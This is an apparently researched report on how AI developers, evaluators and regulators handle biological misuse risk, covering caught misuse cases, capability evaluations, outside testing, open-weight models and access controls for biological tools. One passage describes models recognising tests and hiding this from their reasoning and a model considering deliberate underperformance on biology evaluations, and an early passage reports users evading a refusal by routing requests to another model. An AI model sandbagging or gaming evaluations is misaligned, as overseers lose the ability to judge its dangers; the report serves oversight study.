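In one case, Anthropic blocked a user's request for help with a grant application for research on a virus. It later found that the researchers were using an outside service that bypassed Anthropic's regional restrictions and sent refused requests to another AI model. The case illustrates BioTIER's suggestion that a refusal by one company may just move the question elsewhere. Sharing findings with other developers is a sensible response, but it helps only if those developers act on them.

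Anthropic's statements do not establish that a state directed the five research efforts. It lists suspected state-sponsored groups among the actors in the report as a whole. In the grant case, it said the institution involved was itself a cause for concern, but did not name it or explain why. It has also cited a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological or chemical weapons programmes.

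The users had Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not Fable or Mythos. The only misuse case in the report that involved those stronger models was an attempt to copy a model's abilities. This doesn't show that Fable's strict safeguards worked, because Fable 5 was available for no more than three months of the period, and for most of that time Anthropic sent nearly all of Fable 5's biology requests to an Opus model. The cases suggest that people doing worrying research already find Anthropic's less capable models useful, so restricting only the most powerful version would leave a gap.

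Five cases are also weak evidence of how common such activity is. Anthropic chose them because they were notable and new rather than typical, and nobody can count the misuse that its monitoring missed.

### Can outsiders check these decisions?

In *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks*, Combs quotes an X user who complained that Anthropic "says more stuff that cannot be verified". Some critics also accuse AI companies of spreading alarm to show off how powerful their products are. A company that markets itself partly on safety does benefit from a report that describes only wrongdoers it caught.

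Anthropic has reason to withhold evidence, since the full conversations could help someone repeat the work, and naming researchers would harm people it has not accused of anything. It says it publishes such cases because it has a responsibility to disclose misuse. The authorities and companies that received its findings can examine at least some of the evidence, but their conclusions are not public. An independent reviewer with access to the conversations could confirm the main facts without revealing the science or the names, which would address the complaint about withheld evidence far better than a longer report.

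The other objection is that a private company is deciding which science is legitimate. In the grant case, Anthropic based its judgment partly on the researchers' institution. If that judgment was wrong, they lost a useful tool partly because of where they worked. Anthropic wrote in the report that sophisticated actors use the dual nature of biology to maintain "plausible deniability". That may well be true, but an honest scientist with an unusual project would look much the same and can't easily prove good intentions.

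In the companies' defence, they can't avoid making judgements about risk, since answering every request would also be one. A scientist Anthropic turns away can still do the research by other means. Anthropic also doesn't act entirely alone. It consulted outside experts about the classifier's rules, and after US export controls interrupted access to Mythos 5, it got the government's approval before restoring the model to a set of American organisations. But a programme designed with one country's authorities may treat foreign scientists as suspect for reasons that have little to do with biological safety.

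OpenAI's process has less outside involvement. Its staff judge the applications, and its help page tells applicants who have questions about a decision to refer to the notice they received. The page doesn't mention an independent appeal. OpenAI has also charged for GPT-Rosalind since October, so earning money from approved customers gives it a reason to be generous with large drug companies and little reason to spend time on a small laboratory with an awkward but valuable project.

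## Can evaluations show when a model has become dangerous?

Evaluations are better at showing that a model is too weak to be dangerous than at showing that it has become dangerous. A company could once point to a poor biology score as a reason not to worry. The leading models now pass most standard tests, but a pass doesn't prove that anyone could do harm with a model's help. Anthropic's hardest biological judgement of 2026 therefore rested mainly on the opinions of a few experts.

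### How Anthropic judged Claude Mythos 5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 documents that judgement from start to finish. Anthropic had to decide whether the model behind both had reached the company's lower biological threshold, which concerns known weapons, or its upper threshold, which concerns new weapons.

Anthropic ran most of its tests on an earlier version of the model that didn't refuse requests, because refusals lower scores. It ran the design tests and a crop-defence exercise on the finished model. It didn't compare the two versions directly, but expected their relevant abilities to be similar.

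Anthropic set a score that it would consider notable for each automated test, but published no pass mark for the exercises with people.

| Evidence | Notable score | Result for Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Virology questions (VCT) | 22.1%, the experts' average | 56% |
| Two long virology tasks for agents | Above 0.80 | 0.77 and 0.91 |
| Predicting and designing RNA sequences | Better than three-quarters of 57 people | Passed on both parts |
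| Predicting which altered gene-therapy viruses will assemble | Better than a standard protein model | Passed |
| Planning a crop's defence | None published | Two of three generalist teams beat all the specialist teams |
| Planning an attack on paper, in five teams of three | None published | Every plan had critical gaps |

Anthropic also used red-teaming, in which experts play the attacker and see whether the model gives worrying help. Its own panel and one from the consultancy Deloitte both found the model stronger than its predecessors, and several experts said it did work they would otherwise have taken to a specialist consultant. But the model invented citations and data, gave different estimates of the same quantity in different sessions, and recovered poorly when someone pointed out its mistakes.

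Anthropic's specialists then wrote up the evidence, colleagues commented, and an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision. The lower threshold was easy to judge and the test scores hardly mattered, because Anthropic now treats a strong new model as having crossed it unless there is compelling evidence that it hasn't.

Mythos 5 passed Anthropic's mark on both design tasks, so the automated tests gave no evidence that it was below the upper threshold. That conclusion depended on experts' reports of weaknesses in its originality and strategic judgement.

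Anthropic also listed as a limitation that it couldn't check in a laboratory whether the model's designs would work. This is a gap in the evidence rather than a weakness of the model, and it could hide a dangerous ability as easily as a useless design.

Anthropic concluded in its system card, published on 9 June, that Mythos 5 fell below the upper threshold. It still restricted the public version's help with advanced biology because it thought the model might already be able to replace world-class experts in a few areas. The evaluation therefore affected the safeguards even though the model had not officially crossed the threshold.

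### Why a low score is more informative

A model that can't troubleshoot a routine virology experiment probably can't guide a beginner through a much harder project. That is why low scores could once support a decision not to add safeguards, as they did in 2024 for Claude 3 Opus, which did not reach Anthropic's most cautious biological thresholds. A high score isn't enough to show that a model is dangerous, because a beginner also needs equipment, materials and practical skill, and may get little use from the model without them.

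A high score becomes even less informative when nearly every model gets one. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous, and that a dangerous model would pass a certain test 95% of the time. If only 10% of harmless models pass, a fail cuts the chance of danger to about 1% and a pass raises it to about 70%. If 90% of harmless models pass, the chance of danger after a pass is

(0.20 × 0.95) / (0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.90) = 0.21

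The pass has raised the estimate by one percentage point. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate what researchers mean by a saturated benchmark, which may still measure a real skill but no longer separates dangerous models from the others.

### Epoch AI's critique

Epoch AI examined AI companies' tests in June 2025, three weeks after Anthropic introduced stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4. Benchmarks made up around 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Epoch AI considered the VCT much more informative than the other common benchmarks. In one of those, the model has to find a mistake that the designers added to a published procedure, but a real attacker could look up the correct version.

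Outsiders could not judge many of the remaining tests. In one trial, Anthropic had set its threshold for concern at five times the score of people with only the internet. That group scored 25%, so the threshold appeared to be 125%, and Anthropic hadn't explained whether scores could go above 100%. Epoch AI accepted that publishing some details might help an attacker, but the range of possible scores was unlikely to.

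It also complained that the tests didn't address the doubts of the people most sceptical of the danger. Sceptics argue that an amateur would lack hands-on skill and a well-equipped laboratory, and written tests measure neither. The Active Site trial has since addressed hands-on skill for mid-2025 models, but its organisers supplied the laboratory, so the question about equipment remains open.

Epoch AI still concluded that Anthropic was largely justified in adding the safeguards. The tests didn't give strong evidence that a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, but they made it plausible and hard to rule out. That is a reasonable basis for adding a safeguard whose drawbacks are small compared with the harm it might prevent. It is less helpful at the upper threshold, where a company might have to delay a release or pay for far better security, and might be unable to rule out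 the danger for any future model.

### What is left when models pass the tests

One option is to write harder tests. In July, OpenAI used four tests of practical laboratory knowledge to judge whether GPT-5.6 could help a novice. The models passed three, though OpenAI thought two of those might be saturated. As a precaution, the company treated all three versions of GPT-5.6 as having crossed its lower threshold. For the upper threshold, it used three tests of protein and DNA design, and its best model failed them all. One of these tests required picking the only working protein from five similar candidates, and the model scored 7.6% against a pass mark of 30%.

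OpenAI can therefore still use low scores to argue that a model is below the upper threshold, which is a firmer basis than Anthropic's expert impressions. The argument works only if a dangerous model would need the skills tested. OpenAI's upper threshold also covers a model that can run the whole cycle of laboratory engineering without people, and a test of protein design provides little evidence of whether a model can do that.

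Evaluators can also ask open-ended questions and have experts grade the answers. Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III*, describe a trial of the 1,010-prompt Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark. They argue that most existing benchmarks check whether an answer is right, not whether it gives more help than a search engine, and that existing tests ignore the differences between attackers and the parts of an attack that aren't biology. Their prompts cover these areas, and they chose questions that ordinary searches don't answer well.

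Fifteen experts in biology, biodefence and covert operations graded 942 answers from one model. They scored each answer for accuracy, completeness, novelty, safety and how likely a user would be to accept it. The last score is a clever addition, because an attacker who believes a wrong answer could waste months on it. But each expert graded between 200 and 400 answers, or roughly three to six gradings per answer. That is a lot of expert time for one model when a company may release another within weeks. The scores are also still opinions about text, since nobody tested the answers in a laboratory.

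Expert judgement has the same problem when companies use it directly. *Review of the CB risk determination*, a critique of Anthropic's September verdict on Claude Mythos 5.1, agrees that the model was probably below the upper threshold, but objects that fewer than ten experts may have taken part in the most important exercises and that only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. It also estimates that people who took the RNA test had two to ten times the resources Anthropic allowed the model, so the model's score may have been too low.

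Anthropic made a similar decision about a different danger in February, when it concluded that the risk from its models automating research was very low. Most of the relevant tests were saturated, so the conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 of Anthropic's own staff. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion.

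### Results that nobody can compare

GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published in October 2026, identifies differences in methods, baselines and reporting as an obstacle for regulators. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic both use the VCT, but Anthropic's pass mark is the average expert's score of 22.1%, while OpenAI's is 31%, roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. OpenAI measured GPT-5.6 Sol at 55.5% on the test, and SecureBio measured it at 53.5%.

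Those gaps are harmless, since the model passes either way. They matter more in the gene-therapy test, which Dyno Therapeutics developed in separate versions for the two companies. Anthropic gives the model no labelled examples and requires only that it beat a standard protein model, which every Claude model since Sonnet 4.6 has done. OpenAI provides 5,000 labelled examples and set its provisional pass mark at 0.600, more than twice the standard model's 0.288, and none of its models has reached that. A reader who saw only that Claude had passed and GPT had failed might conclude that Claude was more dangerous, when the difference could come entirely from the pass marks.

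The best reasons for this variety are that different tests catch different dangers and that a company could tune its models to do well or badly on a single official test. These reasons justify running several tests, but not reporting each one differently. Companies could keep their own tests and add a small shared set that someone else runs with the same settings for every model.

Safeguards also need evaluating, but GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* found no agreed way to judge whether they work or to compare them across models.

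### Who chooses what to test

Companies often decide what outside testers may examine, and SecureBio points out that nothing requires the companies to act on the findings. They also have a reason to test lightly, since a worrying result brings delay and expense. Anthropic disclosed no outside assessment of Mythos 5.1's biological dangers, though it let outsiders assess some others, such as the model acting on its own. OpenAI had given SecureBio two pre-release versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and another without refusals, all with the biological filters off.

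In the companies' favour, their staff know a new model best, and an outsider with only a week to test it could easily spend that time on the wrong questions. Anthropic and OpenAI also strengthened their safeguards in 2025 without waiting for proof that their models were dangerous, which a company hiding bad results would be unlikely to do. But neither had to give up a release, so this is weak evidence of how they would treat a result that threatened one.

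### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell it is being tested might behave differently than it would in ordinary use. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 showed signs of this awareness at significant rates and didn't always mention it in its written reasoning. While testing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI studied the broader habit of reasoning about how a task will be graded, which it calls metagaming. Metagaming seemed to increase slightly during training, though the amount varied greatly.

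A model might deliberately do badly on a biology test, in which case a low score would no longer be reassuring. Anthropic noticed that the version without refusals considered refusing or underperforming on a small fraction of harmful or dual-use biology tasks, but it didn't think this had changed its conclusions.

Recognising a test doesn't by itself lower a model's score. Developers can also look inside the model for signs that it recognises a test, then retest it with those signals suppressed, as Anthropic has done in its wider safety tests. This makes deliberate failure on a large scale less likely, but it relies on tools that only the developer can use. Partly for this reason, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders need to see how a model develops, not just test the finished version.

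### Versions for approved customers

Companies have mostly evaluated the standard version of a model offered to outside users. GovAI found that other arrangements, including managed access, get less consistent attention. This is surprising because managed access can give approved customers the most help with advanced biology.

Testing a model without safeguards, as companies already do, only partly shows the most that an approved customer could get from it. A test of the model alone doesn't cover what a skilled team could do by connecting it to specialised software, private data and laboratory robots. It also doesn't show whether the company would notice a stolen account or an approved scientist whose project had changed. That depends on vetting and monitoring, which benchmark scores don't measure.

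### How much risk is too much?

Anthropic said the catastrophic risk from Mythos 5 helping someone develop a new weapon was low, but higher than for any earlier model. It also said that a sophisticated state making a determined attempt could have a significant chance of getting the model's biological abilities without safeguards, for example by stealing the model, but it didn't believe any state was making this a priority. There is no agreed standard for deciding whether these findings should reassure or alarm readers.

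Setting a numerical limit on risk would be difficult because nobody has enough experience of AI-assisted biological attacks to estimate their probability. A company that claimed a risk of one in 10,000 a year would mostly be guessing. Thresholds based on what a model can do avoid this false precision. They do not specify what should happen at each level, but a company can decide that in advance without estimating probabilities, for instance by naming the evaluation results that would delay a release.

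### GovAI's recommendations for Europe

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess biological risks, and a voluntary code explains how they can comply. GovAI found that this leaves companies a lot of discretion, and that the EU's AI Office can see little of how they monitor and respond to worrying findings. Its report makes nine recommendations and names five priority areas:

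- evaluating the risks of managed-access versions
- setting up procedures to monitor models after release, escalate concerns and report incidents
- reporting how well safeguards perform and how well they withstand attempts at misuse
- linking each capability threshold to a named response
- reporting biological uplift in a standard format

The fourth priority would do most to give evaluations consequences, because it would commit a company before it knew the result. Some recommendations depend on the AI Office issuing new guidance or revising the code. None of the five priorities concerns who does the testing, so a company could follow all of them and still test its own models.

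The AI Office is also paying for its own tests. SecureBio (2026) announced in February that it would develop biological evaluations for the Office as part of a consortium led by the research group FAR.AI. The consortium also includes GovAI and Nemesys Insights, the firm behind the Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark. European regulators should therefore get some results that don't come from the developers, although few people advise them.

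### Outside testers

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute are the main government testers. Both have worked on biology, CAISI through a research contract with SecureBio and the British institute through an assessment of five language models in 2024. But neither appears among the named testers in the biology sections of the Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 system cards. The British institute tested Mythos 5 on hacking, alignment (whether a model pursues the goals its developers intend) and how easily people can monitor its reasoning. Either body may have done biological work that it hasn't published.

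SecureBio does most of the visible outside testing in biology. *SecureBio AI* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI have all cited its evaluations. SecureBio also licenses tests to several leading developers and has supplied data to help make their models safer. It therefore earns money from companies it assesses and sometimes judges models it helped to improve. It tries to limit this conflict by disclosing its funding, never letting payment depend on results and keeping some test questions private. Developers can ask it to remove confidential business information from its public reports, but not unfavourable findings.

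Since October, evaluators have also worked inside the companies. The table draws on Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Evaluator | Company | Access | Biology? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Six people with access like an employee's | Its first report was about AI research |
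| SecureBio | Anthropic | Less than METR's, with narrower rights to publish | Its speciality |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Six people for four months, within agreed limits | No, alignment |
| Transluce | OpenAI | On site for six weeks | No, tests of alignment |

OpenAI also signed agreements with METR and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes the work of all four groups as covering alignment, safeguards and monitoring. A review of safeguards could include the biological ones, but the deepest access has so far gone to people studying other dangers. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the pilot appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI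 Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but also judged the access to be much more restrictive than Altman had promised.

Even when evaluators have good access, the public may not see the evidence. Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions, but it can require redactions. METR published its main conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Reports on biological AI would probably need even more redaction, because the details could help attackers as well as competitors. Readers would then depend heavily on the evaluator's reputation and on its right to explain what was missing.

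None of these evaluators can block a release, but they can warn the company and, within limits, the public. The US government has interrupted a release, though not through an evaluation of this kind. After Fable 5 launched in June, the Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals from the model, and Anthropic withdrew it worldwide. Officials feared that people could get around the model's safeguards against hacking, and they raised this concern in informal talks. The department later lifted the restrictions but can reimpose them.

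SecureBio warns that improvising like this would be far more dangerous in biology, where the risk is harder to measure. It wants the US government to require independent biological evaluations of any model it buys or uses, and to offer some legal protection to developers that submit to testing and fix the problems testers find.

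## Who safeguards specialised biological models and open-weight models?

For the most part, nobody safeguards these models. University groups make most of the published biological AI tools, which the big AI companies' promises and account checks don't cover. Developers of open-weight general models can test a model and leave dangerous material out of its training, but they lose control of it once they release it. Most biological tools probably need no safeguard, but the few that need one seem about as easy to obtain as the rest.

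### How many models have safeguards?

The most detailed count comes from Epoch AI, which Sentinel Bio commissioned to catalogue biological AI models released since September 2024. Epoch AI searched three databases of scientific papers and found about 34,000 candidates. It used one language model to discard irrelevant papers and another to extract details of each AI model in the remaining papers, including its training data, availability and safeguards. Staff reviewed the 72 most notable models by hand and checked every entry that reported a safeguard. The final catalogue has 1,196 models, including frontier language models.

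Of more than 1,170 biological AI models, only 3.2% have any documented safeguards, and 2.5% have a documented risk assessment from before release. Safeguards are documented for 95% of the frontier language models and 1.4% of the other models, which works out to about 21 frontier models and 17 others. Only about 12 models outside the frontier group have a documented pre-release risk assessment.

Epoch AI relied on papers, so its count would miss a safeguard that a developer described only on a website. Epoch AI also couldn't see models that drug companies keep in-house, and it left out about 165 papers that it would have had to buy individually. But raising the figure for specialised models from 1.4% to even 10% would require about 100 missed models with safeguards. Epoch AI didn't test whether the safeguards work, so the share of models with effective protection could be lower still.

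An earlier survey, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites, found safeguards on 3% of 375 biological AI tools. The two surveys may have covered different kinds of model, but there is no sign that safeguards have become more common as the field has grown.

### Which tools are worrying?

In September 2025, RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank, published a Global Risk Index to identify which biological AI tools might need safeguards. Some, such as a tool that predicts whether two proteins will bind, may not need any.

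For the *Global Risk Index* (Zakaria, 2026), researchers collected 1,131 tools in eight categories, from protein engineering to laboratory automation. (Chan and colleagues, citing the same index, give the total as 1,107.) The researchers shortlisted 367 that might be among the most capable and chose 57 of these to cover a range of tasks and designs. They rated each of the 57 on its misuse-relevant capabilities, maturity and availability, and combined the ratings into an overall score.

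| Rating | Tools | Share of the 57 | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 13 | 23% | High concern, action recommended |
| Amber | 15 | 26% | Needs a case-by-case follow-up |
| No immediate action | 29 | 51% | No action needed for now |

According to Chan and colleagues, 61.5% of the tools in the highest group (eight of 13) were fully open source. The index also showed no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and how easy it was to get. If developers had weighed the danger when deciding how to release their tools, the riskier ones should have been harder to get.

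A Red rating marks a tool as a priority for investigation but doesn't prove that it is dangerous. Zakaria recommends urgent hands-on testing of the priority tools. In *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety*, Aharony (2026) points out that a catalogue can record whether a model's weights are public but may not show what the model enables someone to do. The researchers picked the 57 tools for variety, so the 23% rated Red isn't a reliable estimate of the share among all biological tools.

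The index is also a snapshot of a fast-changing field. Most of the 57 tools had appeared in the 18 months before the research. RAND is therefore developing a continuously updated successor, which it describes in *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*. Software would search the web for new tools, a specialised language model would make a preliminary assessment of their risk, and experts would then review the tools that look most important.

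The public will see summaries, while trusted governments get the detailed assessments. This is sensible because a public ranking of the most dangerous tools could help people who want to misuse them, but outside scientists will find it hard to challenge individual ratings. RAND also plans a calculator where developers would enter a model's features and their release plans to get a risk estimate and suggested safeguards. RAND says the result won't be a safety certificate. The observatory could make governance much more timely, but it can't require developers to change anything.

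### Why safeguards are rare

University researchers have strong reasons to release everything. People who had tried to restrict access told Carter and Butchello (*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, 2026) that most scientific journals and many funders require researchers to share their data and tools. Openness also lets other scientists check results and build on them, and it helps careers. In *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a University of Virginia academic who serves on promotion committees writes that it took years to get these committees to value open-source software, and that most still wouldn't see a restricted release as a meaningful contribution. A junior scientist who limits access to a model may therefore give up a publication and some credit towards promotion to reduce a risk to other people.

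Restricting access also costs money. Someone has to pay for computers to host the model, lawyers to write the licence, and staff to check users for as long as the tool is available. That is difficult for a laboratory with a small budget and high turnover. A frontier company can spread these costs over millions of customers, but a university group may have a few hundred users who pay nothing.

Even a well-funded, well-intentioned developer would struggle to know whether a tool needed protection. Carter and Butchello found no established way to assign risk levels, and existing assessments by well-resourced developers were specific to their own tools. A model's size is a poor guide to its risk, because larger biological models don't consistently outperform smaller ones. Aharony reports that NTI and Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, have started a working group on how to evaluate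 these models.

Safeguards for language models also transfer badly to biological tools. *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (2023) warned that proposals focused on language models might be less effective for biological tools, which need less computing power and are often developed in the open. A chatbot can recognise a request for a weapon in ordinary language, but a biological tool may receive only a sequence or a structure. In *Know Your Scientist*, Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) argue that filters are a poor fit for biology because nobody can yet reliably predict what a new sequence will do. They would put more effort into checking users, with a three-tier system modelled on banks' anti-money-laundering rules.

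### The case for leaving most tools alone

Many biologists would object that low safeguard counts mostly reflect low risk. Carter and Butchello, who favour restrictions, agree that many tools don't contribute significantly to biosecurity risks. The industry's Frontier Model Forum made a similar distinction in a July 2026 brief, which mostly left out tools for defence, analysis and quality control. Half of the leading tools in the Global Risk Index needed no immediate action. Requiring safeguards on every biological model would create a lot of work for people whose models can do little harm.

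Restrictions would also affect valuable research. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) notes that the nine recommendations RAND published in August 2026 would protect the same tools and datasets that are contributing to medical advances. A model that helps scientists anticipate how a virus will change, for example, is useful for choosing a vaccine. Identity checks may also favour people at famous institutions over those at new or poorer ones, especially in the Global South.

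Some sceptics doubt that a lack of design tools is what keeps attackers from making a biological weapon. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) urged researchers to study the whole process of making one, including materials, skills and laboratories, and not only what a model can do. But it also recommended paying more attention to models developed specifically for biology and less to general-purpose models. Companies have put most of their safeguards on general-purpose models, which deserve less attention even on this sceptical view.

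The objection is convincing for the great majority of tools, and it is a good argument for keeping restrictions narrow. But it doesn't justify leaving eight of the 13 tools of highest concern as freely available as software for cleaning up laboratory data.

### A pledge and a training-data safeguard

Scientists who design proteins with AI made their own commitments in March 2024. More than 90 signed at the start, promising among other things to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders. The pledge came early and from the people who build the tools, but it bound only those who chose to sign, included no penalties and set no standard for protecting a model. Almost two years later, Carter and Butchello found that developers still had few resources for deciding which tools were risky and what to do about them. Every model in Epoch AI's catalogue came out after the pledge. The 1.4%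 figure suggests that a general commitment to responsibility leads to few safeguards on actual models, though it doesn't show that anyone broke a promise.

A more concrete measure is to leave sensitive data out of training, which NTI's *Developing Guardrails for AI Biodesign Tools* (2024) suggested for data on viruses and toxins. This suits academic developers because it needs no staff after release and protects every copy of the model. The developers of Evo 2 and the open version of the protein model ESM3 both did this. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reports that leaving out viral data made both models noticeably worse at tasks involving viruses. The lost performance also affects vaccine researchers.

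When the makers of a popular base model exclude data from its training, dozens of later models may start without that data. About one in five models in Epoch AI's catalogue is adapted from an earlier one, and 58 of these come from a single family of protein models, ESM-2. However, further training can restore some of the ability lost through exclusion, and Chan and colleagues conclude that filtering data isn't enough by itself.

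Researchers also don't know how much a model can infer about one group of organisms from data on others. All life shares a common ancestry, so some of what a model learns from one group may carry over to another. Aharony says experiments could settle this. If much does carry over, restricting a few datasets will achieve little.

### NTI's managed-access framework

Carter and Butchello wrote their framework for NTI after interviewing developers, funders and biosecurity experts. It sorts biological AI tools into four risk levels and describes two kinds of access. A user can download the full model or send requests to a copy running on someone else's computers, as customers of the big AI companies do.

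| Risk level | Example | Who can download it | Who can use a hosted copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Very low | A model that predicts whether proteins interact | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2. Low | A broad protein or genome model with no laboratory validation | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3. Medium | A model of one virus used in gene therapy | Legitimate users with a reason | Identifiable, legitimate users |
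| 4. High | A model trained on high-risk pathogens and validated with new laboratory data | Legitimate users with a specific project | Legitimate users with a reason |

The checks become stricter at each step. To be "identifiable" and "legitimate", a user might need only a working email address and a link to a relevant institution. If users must give a reason for access, they might also have a video call and show evidence of scientific work. If access is for a specific project, the host would look at grant documents or contact a colleague. Carter and Butchello point out that DNA suppliers already go further when a customer orders a high-risk sequence.

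The preference for hosted copies is the best part of the framework. A host can watch for unusual use, keep filters in place and withdraw a tool that proves more dangerous than expected. Hosting can also widen access, because a scientist without programming skills or powerful computers may be unable to use a downloaded model. Restricting downloads therefore conflicts less with openness than the argument about open science suggests.

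Several organisations already restrict access to their biological models. Google DeepMind lets anyone use AlphaFold 3 through its service but gives the weights only to users with an academic or other non-commercial affiliation. Companies that sell biological design through websites also keep their models and data private, though NTI warned in its spring scan that limited access can make it harder for outsiders to know what the models can do.

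The framework's main weakness is that developers choose their own risk levels. They have an incentive to choose a low one, and no accepted test would show that they were wrong. The cost of following the framework is also a problem for small laboratories, though Carter and Butchello suggest that funders could offer free or cheap hosting to developers who manage access properly. That would probably achieve more than another pledge, because it would make the careful choice cheaper. If funders and journals also made following the framework a condition of support and publication, developers would have more reason to follow it, and promotion committees might take restricted releases more seriously.

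Funding alone may not persuade researchers to trust a platform run by the US government. Some of Carter and Butchello's interviewees thought foreign scientists might avoid one. Another concern, raised by one interviewee, was that researchers might not want to identify themselves in case their interests made them a target for funding cuts or intimidation.

### Controls on new pathogen data

Bloomfield and colleagues want to intervene before a model is trained, by controlling the data it could be trained on. They argue that computing power and code are now widely available, while new laboratory data on pathogens still takes money and expertise to produce. They propose five Biosecurity Data Levels, from BDL-0 to BDL-4. More than 100 researchers endorsed the general idea of data controls at a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering.

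Most biological data would be at BDL-0, with no restrictions. BDL-1 would cover general data on the sequences and structures of viruses that infect complex organisms. The higher levels would cover experimental data that links differences between viruses to the harm they can do, first in animals and then in people. Access would require registration at BDL-1, verified identity at BDL-2 and approval for a particular use at BDL-3, with further screening at BDL-4. At the top two levels, scientists would work in a "trusted research environment", running their programs on a secure computer that holds the data. Staff would check the results before releasing them. Health researchers in England already use such a system, OpenSAFELY, to study patients' records.

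Bloomfield and colleagues propose that an independent Pathogen Data Board write the rules in the United States. They designed it to avoid the problems of earlier research oversight, in which funders often supervised their own grantees and privately funded laboratories weren't covered. The board's rules would apply to everyone, guarantee a deadline for decisions and allow appeals. Restrictions would be lifted for any pathogen causing a major outbreak, when scientists need to share data quickly.

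Supporters of open science could gain from the proposal, because securing the most sensitive data would let developers release more models openly with less fear that someone would later train them on it. But the controls would cover only new data, because nobody can recall what is already public. They would do little to limit abilities that a model can get from existing databases. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some models predict how well a virus will do from sequences alone. If that approach keeps improving, their data levels would need revising.

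The controls would also need broad international support. Data crosses borders easily, so a laboratory in a country without such rules could publish data that an American laboratory had to protect. Secure computers powerful enough to train AI models are expensive, so Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to help pay for a shared platform. They suggest that the National Institutes of Health could introduce rules for its own grantees if Congress is slow, though rules limited to grantees would leave the same gap in coverage that they want to close.

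### How far behind are open-weight language models?

Open-weight general models raise a different problem, since their developers are often large companies that could afford careful testing. SecureBio estimates that these models trail closed models by about four months, which matches Epoch AI's figure for the period since January 2026. Epoch AI measured general ability, however, and *Five Things (June 5, 2026)*, a newsletter on AI and biology, cautions that its figure uses a generous definition of catching up. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measured hacking ability and found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025.

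Neither figure measures the gap in biology, which could be larger or smaller. Anthropic introduced its stronger protections with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. If the gap in biology is also six to ten months, anyone could have downloaded a comparable model by some point between November 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos 5's help with advanced biology in June 2026. If the gap is four to seven months, an open-weight equivalent would arrive between October 2026 and January 2027.

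By this estimate, a closed model's safeguards give governments and laboratories a few months to prepare. SecureBio concludes that even the best safeguards offer little practical security if people can freely download a capable, permissive alternative. On its BioTIER test, no open-weight model refused even half of the dangerous questions.

### What developers can do before release

Once someone has downloaded a model, its developer can no longer filter requests or ban users. The model's built-in refusals remain, but further training can remove them. Google could make Gemini stricter in mid-2026 by adding an outside filter, but the developer of an open-weight model with the same weakness could only release a better version and hope people stopped using the old one.

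Before releasing an open-weight model, a developer has to find out what a hostile user could turn it into. Testing only the finished version doesn't show this. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for worst-case tests, in which developers deliberately retrain a model for harm and measure the result. OpenAI did this before it released GPT-oss in August 2025 and concluded that the retrained model stayed below its "High" threshold for biology. But DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which have no published safety framework, haven't said what result would stop a release.

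The Singapore document describes filtering training data as currently the hardest safeguard to remove from an open-weight model. This is consistent with the doubts about filtering in biological tools, because even the safeguard that is hardest to remove may still be inadequate. The document also recommends research on reliably removing dangerous abilities from models and on tracing harmful models to their source. It treats misuse of open-weight models as a shared international concern, because a model released in one country becomes available in every other.

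Open weights have benefits that make a general ban unattractive. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) notes that users can adapt the models to their needs and collaborate more easily. A hospital can also run one without sending patients' data to an outside company. These benefits don't require every model to have advanced virology capabilities, so a developer could withhold or filter the most sensitive abilities and still give most users what they want.

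### When a general model runs the specialised tools

Many biological AI tools are hard to use, which has so far been an accidental safeguard, but agents are removing it. Richard Moulange of CLTR told Transformer for *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that scientists will increasingly put questions to an agent, which will run specialised tools and explain the results in ordinary language.

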